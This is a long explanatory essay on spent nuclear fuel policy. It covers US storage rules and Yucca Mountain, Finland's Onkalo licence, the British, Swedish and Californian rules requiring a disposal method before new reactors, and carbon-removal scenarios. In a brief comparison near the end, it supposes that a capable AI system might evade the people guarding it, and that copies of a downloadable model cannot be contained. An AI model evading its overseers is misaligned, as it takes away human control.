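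The commission suspended final decisions on reactor licences for about two years while its staff prepared the missing study. The staff considered storage for sixty years after a reactor's licence expires, for another century after that, and indefinitely. The commission adopted the results in a 2014 rule and replaced the name "waste confidence" with "continued storage". A court upheld the new rule in 2016.

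The 2014 study explicitly considered the possibility that no repository would ever open, and found that most of the environmental effects would be small. But it assumed that people would guard and inspect the fuel forever and replace the storage casks about once a century. The commission's chair, the geologist Allison Macfarlane, objected to relying on institutions to last indefinitely. The assumption is hard to defend, since engineers wanted a repository because they doubted that anyone would look after the waste for that long.

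### Where American disposal stands in late 2026

American electricity companies had both a fund and a contract, the two safeguards suggested for the factory. From 1983 they paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a federal waste fund, and the Department of Energy contracted to start taking their spent fuel by the end of January 1998, but it has still not started. The companies sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves, and by 2021 the government had paid them about $9 billion, with tens of billions more expected.

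That money comes from taxpayers rather than from the waste fund, which holds over $40 billion that the department cannot spend unless Congress releases it. The fund and the contract ensured that somebody would pay for the failure, but they could not make Nevada accept the waste or Congress keep supporting the project.

In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only site to study for a waste repository. According to Reuters' *WANTED* (2026), President Obama halted the funding in 2010, after the government had spent nearly $15 billion. Nevada had argued that earthquakes, volcanic activity and water movement made the site unsafe. However, according to OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*, the Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Energy cited no technical or safety problem when it moved to end the project. Yucca Mountain is still the only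 site that federal law designates, but Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* describes its licensing as suspended, with no opening date.

The United States has over 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel at 75 sites in 33 states, and the total grows by about 2,000 tons a year, according to a House committee memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). The Department of Energy's figure of about 90,000 metric tons is about the same if the memo uses US short tons. About a quarter of the sites no longer have a working reactor. Roughly a third of Americans live within fifty miles of stored fuel, according to WPLN News' *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026).

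In January 2026 the department began asking states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine waste disposal with more attractive investments such as fuel factories and perhaps new reactors. On 1 December it said it was drafting agreements with Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah, but none was final, as Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) reported. The plan also needs Congress to pass legislation, according to StateImpact Oklahoma's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026).

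Asking for volunteers is better than choosing Nevada against its will, but people living near a proposed site may object even when their governor is willing. Commissioners in three of the Tennessee counties under consideration have voted against the campus. West Virginia withdrew after people near Harpers Ferry discovered that state officials had already offered a local quarry.

### Finland's repository

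Finland also started its reactors without a repository. The first began operating in 1977, and in 1983 the government set a target of starting disposal around 2020. Finland has missed that target by several years, but its Onkalo repository, on the island of Olkiluoto, is nearly finished. The government granted the repository's operating licence on 22 October 2026, according to *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), an announcement by Posiva, the company that will run it. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) calls this the first such licence in the world.

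Workers will seal the fuel in canisters of cast iron and copper and lower them into holes in the bedrock, 400 to 450 metres down. A lining of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will limit the flow of water around each canister. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year and to close the repository in the 2120s.

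Posiva has not yet disposed of any spent fuel. In November 2026, workers took an empty transport cask to the plant where they will pack the canisters, World Nuclear News reported in *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026). STUK, Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority, must still inspect the site before disposal can begin, and Posiva has given no starting date.

Finland left disposal to the companies that produced the waste, whereas the United States made a government department responsible. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes how Finland's Parliament banned the export of spent fuel in 1994, after which the two companies with reactors set up Posiva to dispose of it. The municipality of Eurajoki, which already had reactors, approved the site, and Parliament ratified the plan in 2001. Posiva then had to confirm its surface studies by digging down to the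 depth of the repository. American companies paid the government department to take their waste away, and had no power to build a repository when it failed to do so. Finland also has far less waste and few reactors, so its success does not prove that the same arrangements would work in a larger country.

After forty years of preparation, the engineers still had important safety questions to answer. Posiva replaced the clay in its original design while STUK was reviewing its application. In December 2025, STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* listed the clay's performance as a main uncertainty about long-term safety. By August 2026, STUK was satisfied on the basis of experiments, geology and calculation, since nobody can observe a canister for 100,000 years. As a working facility, Onkalo is close to "in place and paid for", the last stage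 in the table of remedies, but its ability to isolate waste for as long as necessary will remain a prediction.

### Was it a mistake to start?

Critics argue that the NRC licensed American reactors relying on a promise it had no power to keep. The Department of Energy had a legal duty to take the spent fuel. When it failed to do so, the courts made the government pay damages, but nobody built a repository. People living beside closed reactors are now looking after waste that officials had told them would be removed. Leigh Ford, director of the Snake River Alliance in Idaho, complained that the government and the industry "had decades to solve this, and they haven't."

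Thomas Cochran, in his essay for MacLean and Brown, went further and refused to count the benefits of nuclear power when judging its waste. He proposed that the waste should be no more dangerous to later generations than the unmined uranium ore would have been. On this view, cheap electricity for people today cannot make up for a hazard to people in the year 3000, and a reactor without a proven means of disposal does not meet the standard.

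Defenders can reply that the lack of a repository has so far done little measurable harm. After several years in a pool, plants can move spent fuel into steel and concrete casks, which need no pumps for cooling. American plants have used these casks since 1986, and no member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by one. Some pools have leaked radioactive water into the ground, but researchers have not been able to measure any resulting illness.

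The worst waste accidents happened at weapons plants, mostly with liquid waste. Shrader-Frechette describes over 500,000 gallons leaking into the soil at Hanford in Washington State, and an accident near Kasli in the Soviet Union that left twenty-two square miles uninhabitable. The usual explanation for the Soviet accident is a chemical explosion in a tank whose cooling had failed, though she attributes it to a nuclear chain reaction. These cases show how much can go wrong when the people in charge of stored waste neglect it, but they don't show that dry casks are dangerous.

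Defenders also argue that waiting for a repository would have killed people, because coal would have generated much of the electricity instead. In the best-known estimate, the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal would have replaced about 95 per cent of the nuclear electricity and gas the rest. They then multiplied the electricity by the number of deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), using figures of about 29 for coal, 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power.

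A large reactor produces roughly eight terawatt-hours a year, so on these figures replacing it with coal would cause about 230 deaths a year, roughly three times the 75 that Sutcliffe cited. Both estimates are far above any plausible annual death toll from a reactor's stored waste, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the total is. Kharecha and Hansen's own range ran from about a quarter of their central estimate to about four times it.

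Their estimate has several other weaknesses:

- The death rates came from European studies. Coal plants in other countries may have been dirtier, or may have had more people living downwind.
- Without nuclear power, countries might have used less electricity or built more dams, wind turbines and gas plants. Critics including Benjamin Sovacool made a similar objection soon after publication.
- Deaths from the Chernobyl disaster are disputed, with some estimates well above the total of about 4,900 that Kharecha and Hansen gave for nuclear power as a whole. Even 50,000 more deaths would reduce the net benefit by less than 3 per cent.
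- They could not count harm that the waste may cause in the future.

The assumption about what would have replaced nuclear power matters most. If fossil fuels had supplied only half of the missing electricity, and harmless sources the rest, the estimate would fall to about 0.9 million. That is still an enormous number of lives. A rule that required a licensed repository before any reactor could open would have kept every reactor in the world shut until October 2026, unless the rule itself had made governments build one sooner. (Sweden and California did make new reactors depend on a disposal method.)

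So the decision to start was probably much better for people alive in the late twentieth century than waiting would have been, even though the official forecasts of a remedy were badly wrong. It has turned out well so far because there was a cheap, temporary way to contain the waste when the permanent one did not arrive. This is a stronger reply to the argument that reactors should never have opened without a repository than it is to Cochran. People who lived longer because the air was cleaner cannot consent on behalf of those who will inherit the waste, and seventy years is a tiny fraction of the time it stays dangerous.

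### Keeping the waste within reach

A person can think the reactors should never have opened and still hope for a better way to deal with the fuel they left behind. Shrader-Frechette took roughly this position in 1993, when she argued for storing the waste for a century in a form that could be monitored and retrieved. Meanwhile, scientists would continue to test sites for deep burial, and host communities would have to negotiate and agree to the terms.

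She argued against immediate burial mainly because so little could be known about its long-term results. Engineers had less than a century of experience with nuclear waste but were making predictions about thousands of centuries. American rules required the steel canisters to last as little as 300 years, and government experts admitted that a repository would leak at some point in the next 10,000 years. People monitoring a storage site can find and repair a leak, but a leak from a sealed, unattended repository may go unnoticed until the water is contaminated.

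Some of her evidence was weaker. She cited an official projection, based on past leaks, of about twelve cancers per century at each existing waste site, and concluded that cancer deaths could reach hundreds of thousands per site over 10,000 years. At that rate, the total would be about 1,200. The projection also came from sites where workers had stored waste badly near the surface, so it is weak evidence about canisters in deep rock.

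She also argued that human error might be an insoluble problem, since fragile and short-lived institutions have to operate any technology. That objection applies more strongly to her own proposal of storage than to burial, because a store depends on people doing their work properly for as long as it holds the waste, while a repository depends on them only until it is sealed. Storage may last much longer than a century if every generation decides to wait.

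The usual objection to retrievable storage is that it passes both the work and the danger to later generations. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, made the same point when Onkalo received its licence, HeadTopics' *Finlandia* reported. Later generations would also need to guard the fuel against theft. Spent fuel's intense radiation helps to protect the plutonium inside, because thieves could not safely handle it. After a century, only about a tenth of the caesium that emits much of this radiation is left, but nearly all of the plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, remains. The fuel is then easier for both engineers and thieves to move.

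The United States has ended up with something like Shrader-Frechette's policy by default. The waste sits in monitored, retrievable storage, but the towns around the reactors never negotiated terms for keeping it indefinitely, and a third of the century she proposed has passed without a better method. In Idaho, government scientists have received $7 million to study whether one kind of molten-salt fuel can be used repeatedly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *These scientists are trying to reuse nuclear fuel to reduce waste* (2026). One of them said that approval of a new fuel can take up to twenty years. Even if the work succeeds, it will mostly help with fuel for a kind of reactor that is rare today. France already reprocesses spent fuel on a commercial scale, but this leaves high-level waste that still needs a repository.

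Some waiting is useful even if people learn nothing new, because cooler fuel is easier to bury. Those who want to keep the waste accessible for longer than that need to show that there is a serious research programme and money for guards. A general expectation that science will advance is not enough, although relying on it here does less harm than using it to justify making more waste.

The two policies also differ less in practice than in principle. When construction was approved, World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository* reported that the Finnish government required Posiva to analyse how it could retrieve the fuel. The company must also update its case for long-term safety within ten years. Onkalo is due to stay open until the 2120s, so Finns will have about a century to change their minds. If they do nothing, most of the waste will already be underground by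 then.

### How far other technologies resemble nuclear waste

Storage could stand in for a repository because of several features of the waste. It is passive: solid fuel in a cask does not reproduce, spread by itself or try to get out. It is in a known place, so people can put a fence round it and check whether it is still there. Its radioactivity also declines, so the task gets easier, however slowly. Other hazards share these features to different degrees:

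| Hazard | Does it stay where people put it? | Can people find and guard it? | Does it weaken with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel in casks | Yes, unless the cask fails or someone moves it | Yes | Yes, over centuries and millennia |
| Mercury or arsenic waste | Yes, while the containment holds | Yes | No |
| Asbestos in a building | Yes, until someone disturbs it | Yes, if the owners keep records | No |
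| Carbon dioxide in the air | No | No | Partly, but some remains for thousands of years |
| An engineered organism that can breed in the wild | No | Only before release or very soon after | It may die out or multiply |
| An AI model that people can download | No, because people can copy it | Only while few people have copies | The copies do not decay |

Mercury waste is similar enough to spent fuel for the same reasoning to apply, except that it can't be expected to become safe over time. The reasoning also covers the factory's sludge, at least until the lining fails. Once either poison reaches a river, it spreads, and the store offers no further protection, even if it worked for thirty years.

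Carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere as soon as it leaves a chimney, so it cannot be held in temporary storage until there is a better method. An engineered insect that can breed may spread far beyond its release site, and the population could be larger by the time anyone finds a way to control it. An AI system, unlike waste, can act, and a capable one might evade the people guarding it. With these technologies, the equivalent of a waste cask has to be in use before release, such as a laboratory cage for the insects or restricted access to the AI model.

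A nuclear reactor shares only some of the features of nuclear waste. Its core is in a known, guarded place, but it can melt within hours if the cooling fails, as three cores did at Fukushima in 2011. Operators then need a remedy that is already on site, because anything learned from another century of research would come too late.

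## What happened where the law demanded proof of a disposal method first?

American regulators let reactors start because they expected a repository to follow. In 1976 and 1977, people in Britain, Sweden and California tried to make any major expansion of nuclear power wait until somebody had shown how to dispose of the waste. In Britain the proposal remained advice to ministers, while Sweden and California passed laws.

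### Britain's recommendation 27

A royal commission chaired by the physicist Sir Brian Flowers reported on nuclear power in September 1976. The commission opposed any commitment to a large programme of fission power until it had been "demonstrated beyond reasonable doubt that a method exists" for containing long-lived, highly radioactive waste safely and indefinitely. The MP Peter Rost read out this recommendation, number 27, in a Commons debate that December (Hansard, 1976).

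The commission used that standard, which protects the accused in criminal courts, to protect later generations, so any serious doubt would count against the reactors. It had reasons to distrust the industry. Work on turning liquid waste into glass had stopped for a long period in the 1960s. Neither the Atomic Energy Authority nor British Nuclear Fuels had told the commission that finding a means of final disposal was urgent, although both envisaged large nuclear programmes.

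The standard of proof was strict, but it applied only to a "large programme". Existing stations could keep running, and the commission thought it would be unwise to give up fission altogether. It was most worried about fast reactors, which use plutonium as fuel and can produce more of it than they consume. It also wanted more support for other energy sources, because without them a government might feel it had to build reactors. Rost complained that Britain was spending about £80 million a year on nuclear research and about £1 million on solar and wave power, so nobody could say what the alternatives would cost.

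The government replied in May 1977. Peter Shore, the environment secretary, told the Commons that waste problems must be dealt with before any large additional programme of the kind that worried the commission (Hansard, 1977). But he also said that the decisions due soon on ordinary and fast reactors would not commit the country to such a programme. He gave no figure for "large", so ministers could accept the recommendation and keep ordering reactors.

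They authorised two more stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, in January 1978. In December 1979 a new government announced plans to order about one station a year for ten years, although nobody had yet met the commission's test. Two years later the government abandoned test drilling for high-level waste after local protests. The electricity industry built only one of the planned stations, Sizewell B. High costs and the privatisation of the industry stopped the others, rather than recommendation 27.

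The report had some effect on how Britain managed its waste. Shore moved responsibility for waste policy from the energy department to environment ministers, took control of the Atomic Energy Authority's budget for waste research, and promised an independent advisory committee. But in 2008 the government decided to allow new nuclear stations on the basis that effective arrangements for their waste would exist in future. Hinkley Point C is now under construction, and Britain still has no site for a repository.

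### Sweden's Stipulation Act

Thorbjörn Fälldin, the leader of Sweden's Centre Party, campaigned against nuclear power in 1976 and became prime minister in a coalition with two parties that supported it. The Stipulation Act of April 1977 was their compromise. It applied to reactors whose owners had not yet sought final approval to start them by October 1976. To load fuel, the owners now needed special permission from the government, and there were two ways to get it, as KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979) explains:

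- They could produce a contract for reprocessing the spent fuel, and show "how and where" the resulting high-level waste could have an "absolutely safe final storage".
- They could show the same for spent fuel that nobody was going to reprocess.

The Swedish words *helt säker* can also be translated as "completely safe". Nobody could meet either version if it were read literally, since engineers cannot show that even a bridge is completely safe. The act's effect therefore depended on what officials would accept as proof.

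Sweden's four nuclear utilities set up KBS, a project named after the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety", in December 1976, before Parliament had passed the bill. KBS published its first design only a year later. A foreign plant would reprocess the fuel and melt the waste into glass. Thirteen reactors running for thirty years would produce enough of this glass to fill 9,000 steel cylinders. The cylinders would stay in storage for about thirty years while their heat output fell by half. Workers would then seal each one in lead and titanium, lower it into a hole in the bedrock 500 metres down, and pack sand and clay around it.

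KBS relied on several barriers, so that the failure of one would not release the waste. It expected the titanium to last at least 1,000 years and the lead at least 500 more, but assumed only 1,000 years for both together. Groundwater would then reach the glass, and KBS calculated from tests that flowing water would take 3,000 years to dissolve a layer one millimetre thick. The clay would slow most of what dissolved.

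By the stages described earlier, the whole system had been shown in principle, and some parts were further along. A French plant at Marcoule had handled similar cylinders for years, and KBS had tested a way of spraying the clay mixture into place. Nobody had built a repository of this kind. KBS had not chosen a site and stressed that it was not looking for one to propose. It had investigated five areas because the act required the owners to show where safe storage was possible.

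### The dispute over Ringhals 3

The owners of two reactors, Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, used this report to apply for permission to load fuel. The government refused on 5 October 1978. It accepted KBS's methods but held that nobody had shown a suitable body of rock large enough for the waste was available. The coalition, divided over nuclear power from the start, broke up within days.

A minority Liberal government took over. The utilities drilled more holes at Sternö, near Karlshamn on the south coast, and the Nuclear Power Inspectorate asked a group of geologists to review the results. Most of them doubted that the drilling had found enough sound rock. The inspectorate's board still decided in March 1979 that the owners had met the condition, and in June the government gave them permission to load the fuel. By then the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had led Sweden's politicians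 to call a referendum, so the reactors had to wait. In March 1980 most voters backed options that let twelve reactors run before a gradual phase-out, which allowed the owners to go ahead.

Critics could fairly say that the government had bent its own law. The case for storage at Sternö had been doubtful, and a few more boreholes could not prove it "absolutely safe". Most of the geologists who reviewed the results were not convinced. The wording of the act was the same as when the application was refused, but a new government had taken office before the approval. Even so, the refusal had made the reactor owners collect evidence they would otherwise have done without. In Britain, where ministers had accepted a similar principle without making it law, reactor builders did not have to drill any test holes.

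In 1984 a new Act on Nuclear Activities replaced the Stipulation Act and dropped the demand for absolute safety. Reactor owners had to show a disposal method with acceptable safety and radiation protection. They also had to carry out a research programme and submit it for official review every three years, so they could not stop work on disposal once they had permission to run a reactor. That year the government approved fuel loading at the last two reactors, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, based on a new disposal design called KBS-3. KBS-3 omitted reprocessing and placed the spent fuel itself in copper canisters surrounded by bentonite clay.

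Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 had therefore started on the basis of a method that Sweden never used. It gave up reprocessing, and the engineers replaced the lead and titanium with copper. This weakens the claim that the act made Sweden prove its remedy first. But KBS-3 kept the first design's main idea of putting metal and clay barriers deep in old rock. The owners had a specific plan that others could criticise and the engineers could improve. The American government's forecast of an opening date gave critics much less to examine.

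### From KBS-3 to Forsmark

Finding a real site took much longer. The utilities' waste company, SKB, met protests when it drilled around the country in the 1980s, and later looked for municipalities willing to be studied. It chose Forsmark, on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm, in 2009 and applied for a licence in 2011.

Some researchers in Stockholm had argued that copper could corrode in oxygen-free water, which might make the canisters fail too early. In 2018 the Land and Environment Court advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB resolved such doubts, but Sweden's radiation safety authority thought the evidence was good enough. The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, nearly 45 years after Parliament had passed the Stipulation Act.

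SKB received its environmental permit in October 2024 and began work on the site in January 2025. Before it could excavate the repository itself, it needed the radiation authority to approve a further safety report. It plans to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s. The Finnish repository at Onkalo uses the same KBS-3 method and is ahead of the Swedish one.

Sweden's six working reactors are the ones that had not yet started when the Stipulation Act became law, since all the older ones have been closed by their owners. The six have run for about four decades without a repository, as American reactors have. The Act required a credible design for disposal before they could start, but left disposal itself to later work.

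### California's missing finding

California passed its laws in 1976, shortly before voters decided on Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear power much more severely. Most utilities supported the laws, hoping to head off the proposition, according to the Online Archive of California. Voters rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one, but the laws remained.

Section 25524.2 of the California Public Resources Code prohibits building a nuclear plant until a federal agency has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for the permanent disposal of high-level waste. The state's Energy Commission must also find that this technology exists and report its reasons to the Legislature. Either house then has 100 legislative days to reject the finding. The disposal facility itself does not have to be available when the commission makes its finding. A companion section sets a similar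 condition for plants that need their fuel reprocessed.

The exemption for Diablo Canyon and San Onofre covered two units at each plant. All four were large reactors, and they began commercial operation between 1983 and 1986, after California had passed its law. Like Sweden's act, California's law treated projects differently depending on how far along they were.

Sundesert, San Diego Gas & Electric's proposed plant in the desert near Blythe, did not get an exemption. The company had bought the land in 1975 and filed its first notice in February 1976, a few months before the law passed. San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection* describes what followed. In December 1977 the Energy Commission gave preliminary approval to the $3 billion project but halved its size. A month later it urged the Legislature not to exempt Sundesert from the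 waste law. The commission had found no particular fault with the plant, but no nuclear plant had a way to dispose of its waste. Legislators did not pass the exemption, and the company gave up the project in 1978.

The utilities had expected something very different. The Los Angeles Times (1986) described a Rand Corporation study of their plans in 1972, which found that building every plant they had in mind along the coast would have put cooling towers every eight miles by 2000.

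Three utilities asked the commission to reconsider its finding on waste. It refused in March 1978, in an order reproduced in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition* (Ryan, 1978). The commission called its decision advisory and promised to keep reviewing it because it expected significant developments, including federal standards and design rules due in 1978 and 1979 and a pilot waste plant in New Mexico due by the mid-1980s. The commissioners had refused to let anyone build on the basis of a hoped-for remedy, but they too expected one fairly soon. The New Mexico plant opened in 1999 and takes only defence waste.

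### A threshold about money

The utilities challenged the law in federal court, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that safety was a federal matter but upheld the law, because states could still decide economic questions, such as whether they needed more power and what kind of plant should supply it. The court accepted that California's purpose was economic: without a settled way to dispose of the waste, nobody could tell what electricity from a new plant would eventually cost.

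The law also did not conflict with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to keep licensing reactors, because a federal licence allows a company to build a plant but does not oblige it to. Congress had passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act only months earlier, but the court did not think Congress had meant to use the Act to decide for the states whether building could resume.

The utilities thought, with some reason, that the economic purpose was a pretext. In the university's account, the 1978 finding was that nuclear plants were unsafe without a means of disposal. Whatever the legislators' motives, the ruling meant that California could lawfully defend its threshold only as a way to protect customers from an unknown bill, whereas Flowers, in Britain, wanted to protect later generations from the waste. A reliable price for a century of storage would therefore weaken California's argument,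 even if the waste were just as dangerous.

The Energy Commission has never made the required finding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists, according to the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did conclude in 1984 that a repository was feasible, but that is a weaker finding. The analysis lists six bills between 2007 and 2025 to repeal the moratorium or exempt some reactors from it. All six failed in that committee, one without a hearing. A seventh, for reactors of 20 megawatts or less, failed a vote there on 6 April 2026.

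### How a bill to exempt new reactors became a study

Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647 on 20 February 2026. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the first version would have exempted "advanced nuclear reactors" from the 1976 conditions if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed their design since the start of 2005. Owners would have had to show that their reactors improved on older ones, but would not have needed a way to dispose of the waste.

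Environmental groups, including the Sierra Club's California branch and the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote to the chair of the natural resources committee to object, the Davis Vanguard (2026) reported. They pointed out that the exemption would let in conventional reactors as well as small and novel ones. On 16 April, four days before the committee was due to hear the bill, an amendment replaced the exemption with a study. The committee then passed the bill by 11 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026).

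Some opponents objected to the study too, expecting it to be biased and incomplete. They said the Energy Commission would have too little time and the bill left out important costs. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) shows that its staff agreed the deadline was too short and the cost of keeping nuclear fuel secure was missing. Legislators revised the bill on both points. The Assembly approved the final version by 71 votes to 1 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

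The bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) leaves the 1976 threshold in force. It requires the Energy Commission to assess by 1 January 2028 whether new nuclear plants could help California reach its goal of zero-carbon electricity by 2045. The commission must also compare the plants' waste and costs with those of other sources and recommend changes to state law, including the two sections that set the conditions on waste. It may study nuclear power despite the moratorium. Calderon had complained that state agencies left nuclear power out of their modelling in 2021 because of the moratorium, so legislators could not see what it was costing.

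In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), Calderon says the study will give the state the information "to make a new choice", citing the need for clean, steady and affordable power. That need is a reason to think the threshold now has greater drawbacks, but it does not show that anyone has met it.

### Why the results differed

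| | Britain | Sweden | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice that ministers accepted in part | Law | Law |
| What someone had to show | A safe method, beyond reasonable doubt | How and where "absolutely safe" storage was possible | A demonstrated means of permanent disposal |
| Who had to supply it | Nobody in particular | The reactor owners | In practice, the federal government |
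| Who decided | Ministers | The government, advised by its inspectorate | A federal agency, the Energy Commission and the Legislature |
| Reactors since | Three new stations, with more being built | Six | Four exempted units and no others |
| Repository by late 2026 | No site | Approved, with work begun on the site | None |

The strictness of the wording explains little about the outcomes. "Absolutely safe" is a harder test than "demonstrated", yet Swedish reactors passed it within about two years, while nobody in California has passed the easier test in fifty years. In Britain, ministers decided when the test applied, so the definition of a large programme mattered more than the standard of proof.

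California's law requires a federal agency to approve the disposal technology, so a repository abroad does not satisfy it. If Posiva buries its first canisters successfully, Californians may reasonably say that a means of disposal has been demonstrated, but the law would still bar new reactors until an American agency approved a disposal method.

That phrase also determined who could supply the remedy. In Sweden, the companies that wanted to start the reactors had to produce the design, and their expensive plants stood idle until they did. They hired engineers before the bill had passed. A Californian utility could not have got its plant approved this way, however much it spent, because the federal government was responsible for disposal, and federal officials had little reason to hurry because of one state's moratorium.

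Finland, like Sweden, made reactor owners responsible for disposal, but it did not share Sweden's rule that they must show a disposal method before loading fuel. Finland is about to have the first working repository. This suggests that Sweden's disposal programme is due more to the owners' responsibility than to the rule, although the rule probably made them start sooner.

Politics mattered most where the evidence left room for argument. In Sweden, the law and the companies stayed the same from 1978 to 1979, but a change of government and some extra drilling turned a refusal into permission. The Swedish state also owned one of the four utilities, so refusing was expensive for the government. In California, Governor Jerry Brown had appointed all five energy commissioners who made the negative finding, and many people blamed him for the loss of Sundesert. But commissioners later appointed by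 Republican governors did not make a positive finding either. Brown's politics may explain why the first decision was firm, but not why fifty years passed without a positive finding, which the lack of a federally approved means of disposal can explain.

### What the outcomes cost

Sweden's reactors provide a little under a third of its electricity with almost no air pollution, but the country has produced several more decades of waste while relying on a disposal design that the government's geological reviewers doubted. The spent fuel sits in pools in a rock cavern at Oskarshamn, and the reactor owners pay for its disposal through a fee on the electricity they sell. If the copper canisters turn out to be worse than SKB expects, people living near Forsmark in the distant future will suffer much of the harm.

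The effect of California's moratorium is harder to work out, because the state might not have built many reactors anyway. American companies cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, whether or not the state had a moratorium. High costs were a large part of the reason and remain an obstacle. The two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate.

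If the law did prevent one large reactor, though, and gas plants supplied the eight terawatt-hours a year it would have produced, their air pollution would have caused about 24 deaths a year, or nearly 1,000 over forty years. This estimate assumes about three deaths per terawatt-hour, the rate Kharecha and Hansen used for gas. Coal plants would have caused over 9,000 deaths in the same forty years. The gas plants would also have released roughly three million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

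In exchange, later generations would have been spared about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, or 800 tonnes over the same period. That is less than 1 per cent of what the United States already stores. If casks and a future repository can safely hold the rest, they can probably hold this too, and California will have given up a great deal to avoid a small addition to an existing hazard. Someone who doubts that they can will say that the 800 tonnes would worsen a problem nobody knows how to solve, and that California could have replaced the reactor with wind, solar power or lower demand instead of gas.

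Despite the threshold, spent fuel remains at California's nuclear plants, including closed ones, and the state's electricity customers have paid billions of dollars towards the federal repository. California also still depends on Diablo Canyon, one of the plants it exempted in 1976, for almost 9 per cent of the electricity generated in the state. The plant's owner had planned to close it by 2025, but legislators voted in 2022 to keep it open for up to five more years, and the Governor of California (2026) welcomed federal approval to continue running it. The plant will produce more spent fuel for as long as it runs, still without the means of disposal that the state requires for any new plant.

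## Is planning on later carbon removal the same gamble?

Almost all the world's coal-fired power stations opened with no way to deal with their carbon dioxide. The gas goes into the air, whereas spent nuclear fuel is kept in a guarded store while people look for a better solution. Many plans for limiting global warming now depend on carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. Forests already do this on a large scale, but the newer methods in the plans have so far removed very little.

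### How removal entered the plans

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that eventual warming depends mainly on the total people emit, rather than on when they emit it. Scientists can therefore estimate a carbon budget for any temperature limit, which is the amount people can still emit before passing that limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) gave a budget of 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes for a likely chance of staying below 2°C. The world was then emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year, which would use up that budget in fifteen to thirty years.

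Removal lets people exceed the carbon budget for a while. If people will take a tonne out of the air in 2080, they can emit an extra tonne today and still meet the target in 2100. In between, the temperature overshoots the limit and later comes back down. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal (2026) explains that net zero, where removals equal emissions, only stops the rise, and that people have to remove more than they emit to reverse it.

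The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land and climate, and often calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. Anderson and Peters complained that these models often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies and give less weight to later costs. If removing a tonne in fifty years will cost $200, that is about $17 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, so in the model it is cheaper than a cut that costs $50 now. By 2018, about 87 per cent of the scenarios for 2°C and all of those for 1.5°C included removal, according to the philosopher Lenzi in *The ethics of negative emissions* (2018).

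Modellers relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operators capture the gas and bury it. In a model, BECCS both supplies energy and removes carbon, so it looks like good value.

### The scenarios and the present

Overshoot is now part of every serious plan for 1.5°C. The lowest peak in current scenarios is around 1.7°C, with an even chance of staying below it, according to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026). To find out how much removal the return would take, Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, compared results from eight modelling teams. In one set of scenarios, all countries cut emissions as fast as the modellers thought feasible. In another, they kept to their current pledges for ten years and only then made the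 same effort. These are the median amounts, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide removed per year:

| | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest cuts: all removal | 3.9 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| Fastest cuts: newer methods only | 0.4 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Ten-year delay: all removal | 3.1 | 7.0 | 23.6 |
| Ten-year delay: newer methods only | 0.2 | 2.2 | 16.7 |

Emissions cuts still account for most of the effort to reach net zero. In the scenarios with the fastest cuts, carbon removal supplies only about 16 per cent of it. After net zero, removal has to keep growing to bring the temperature down.

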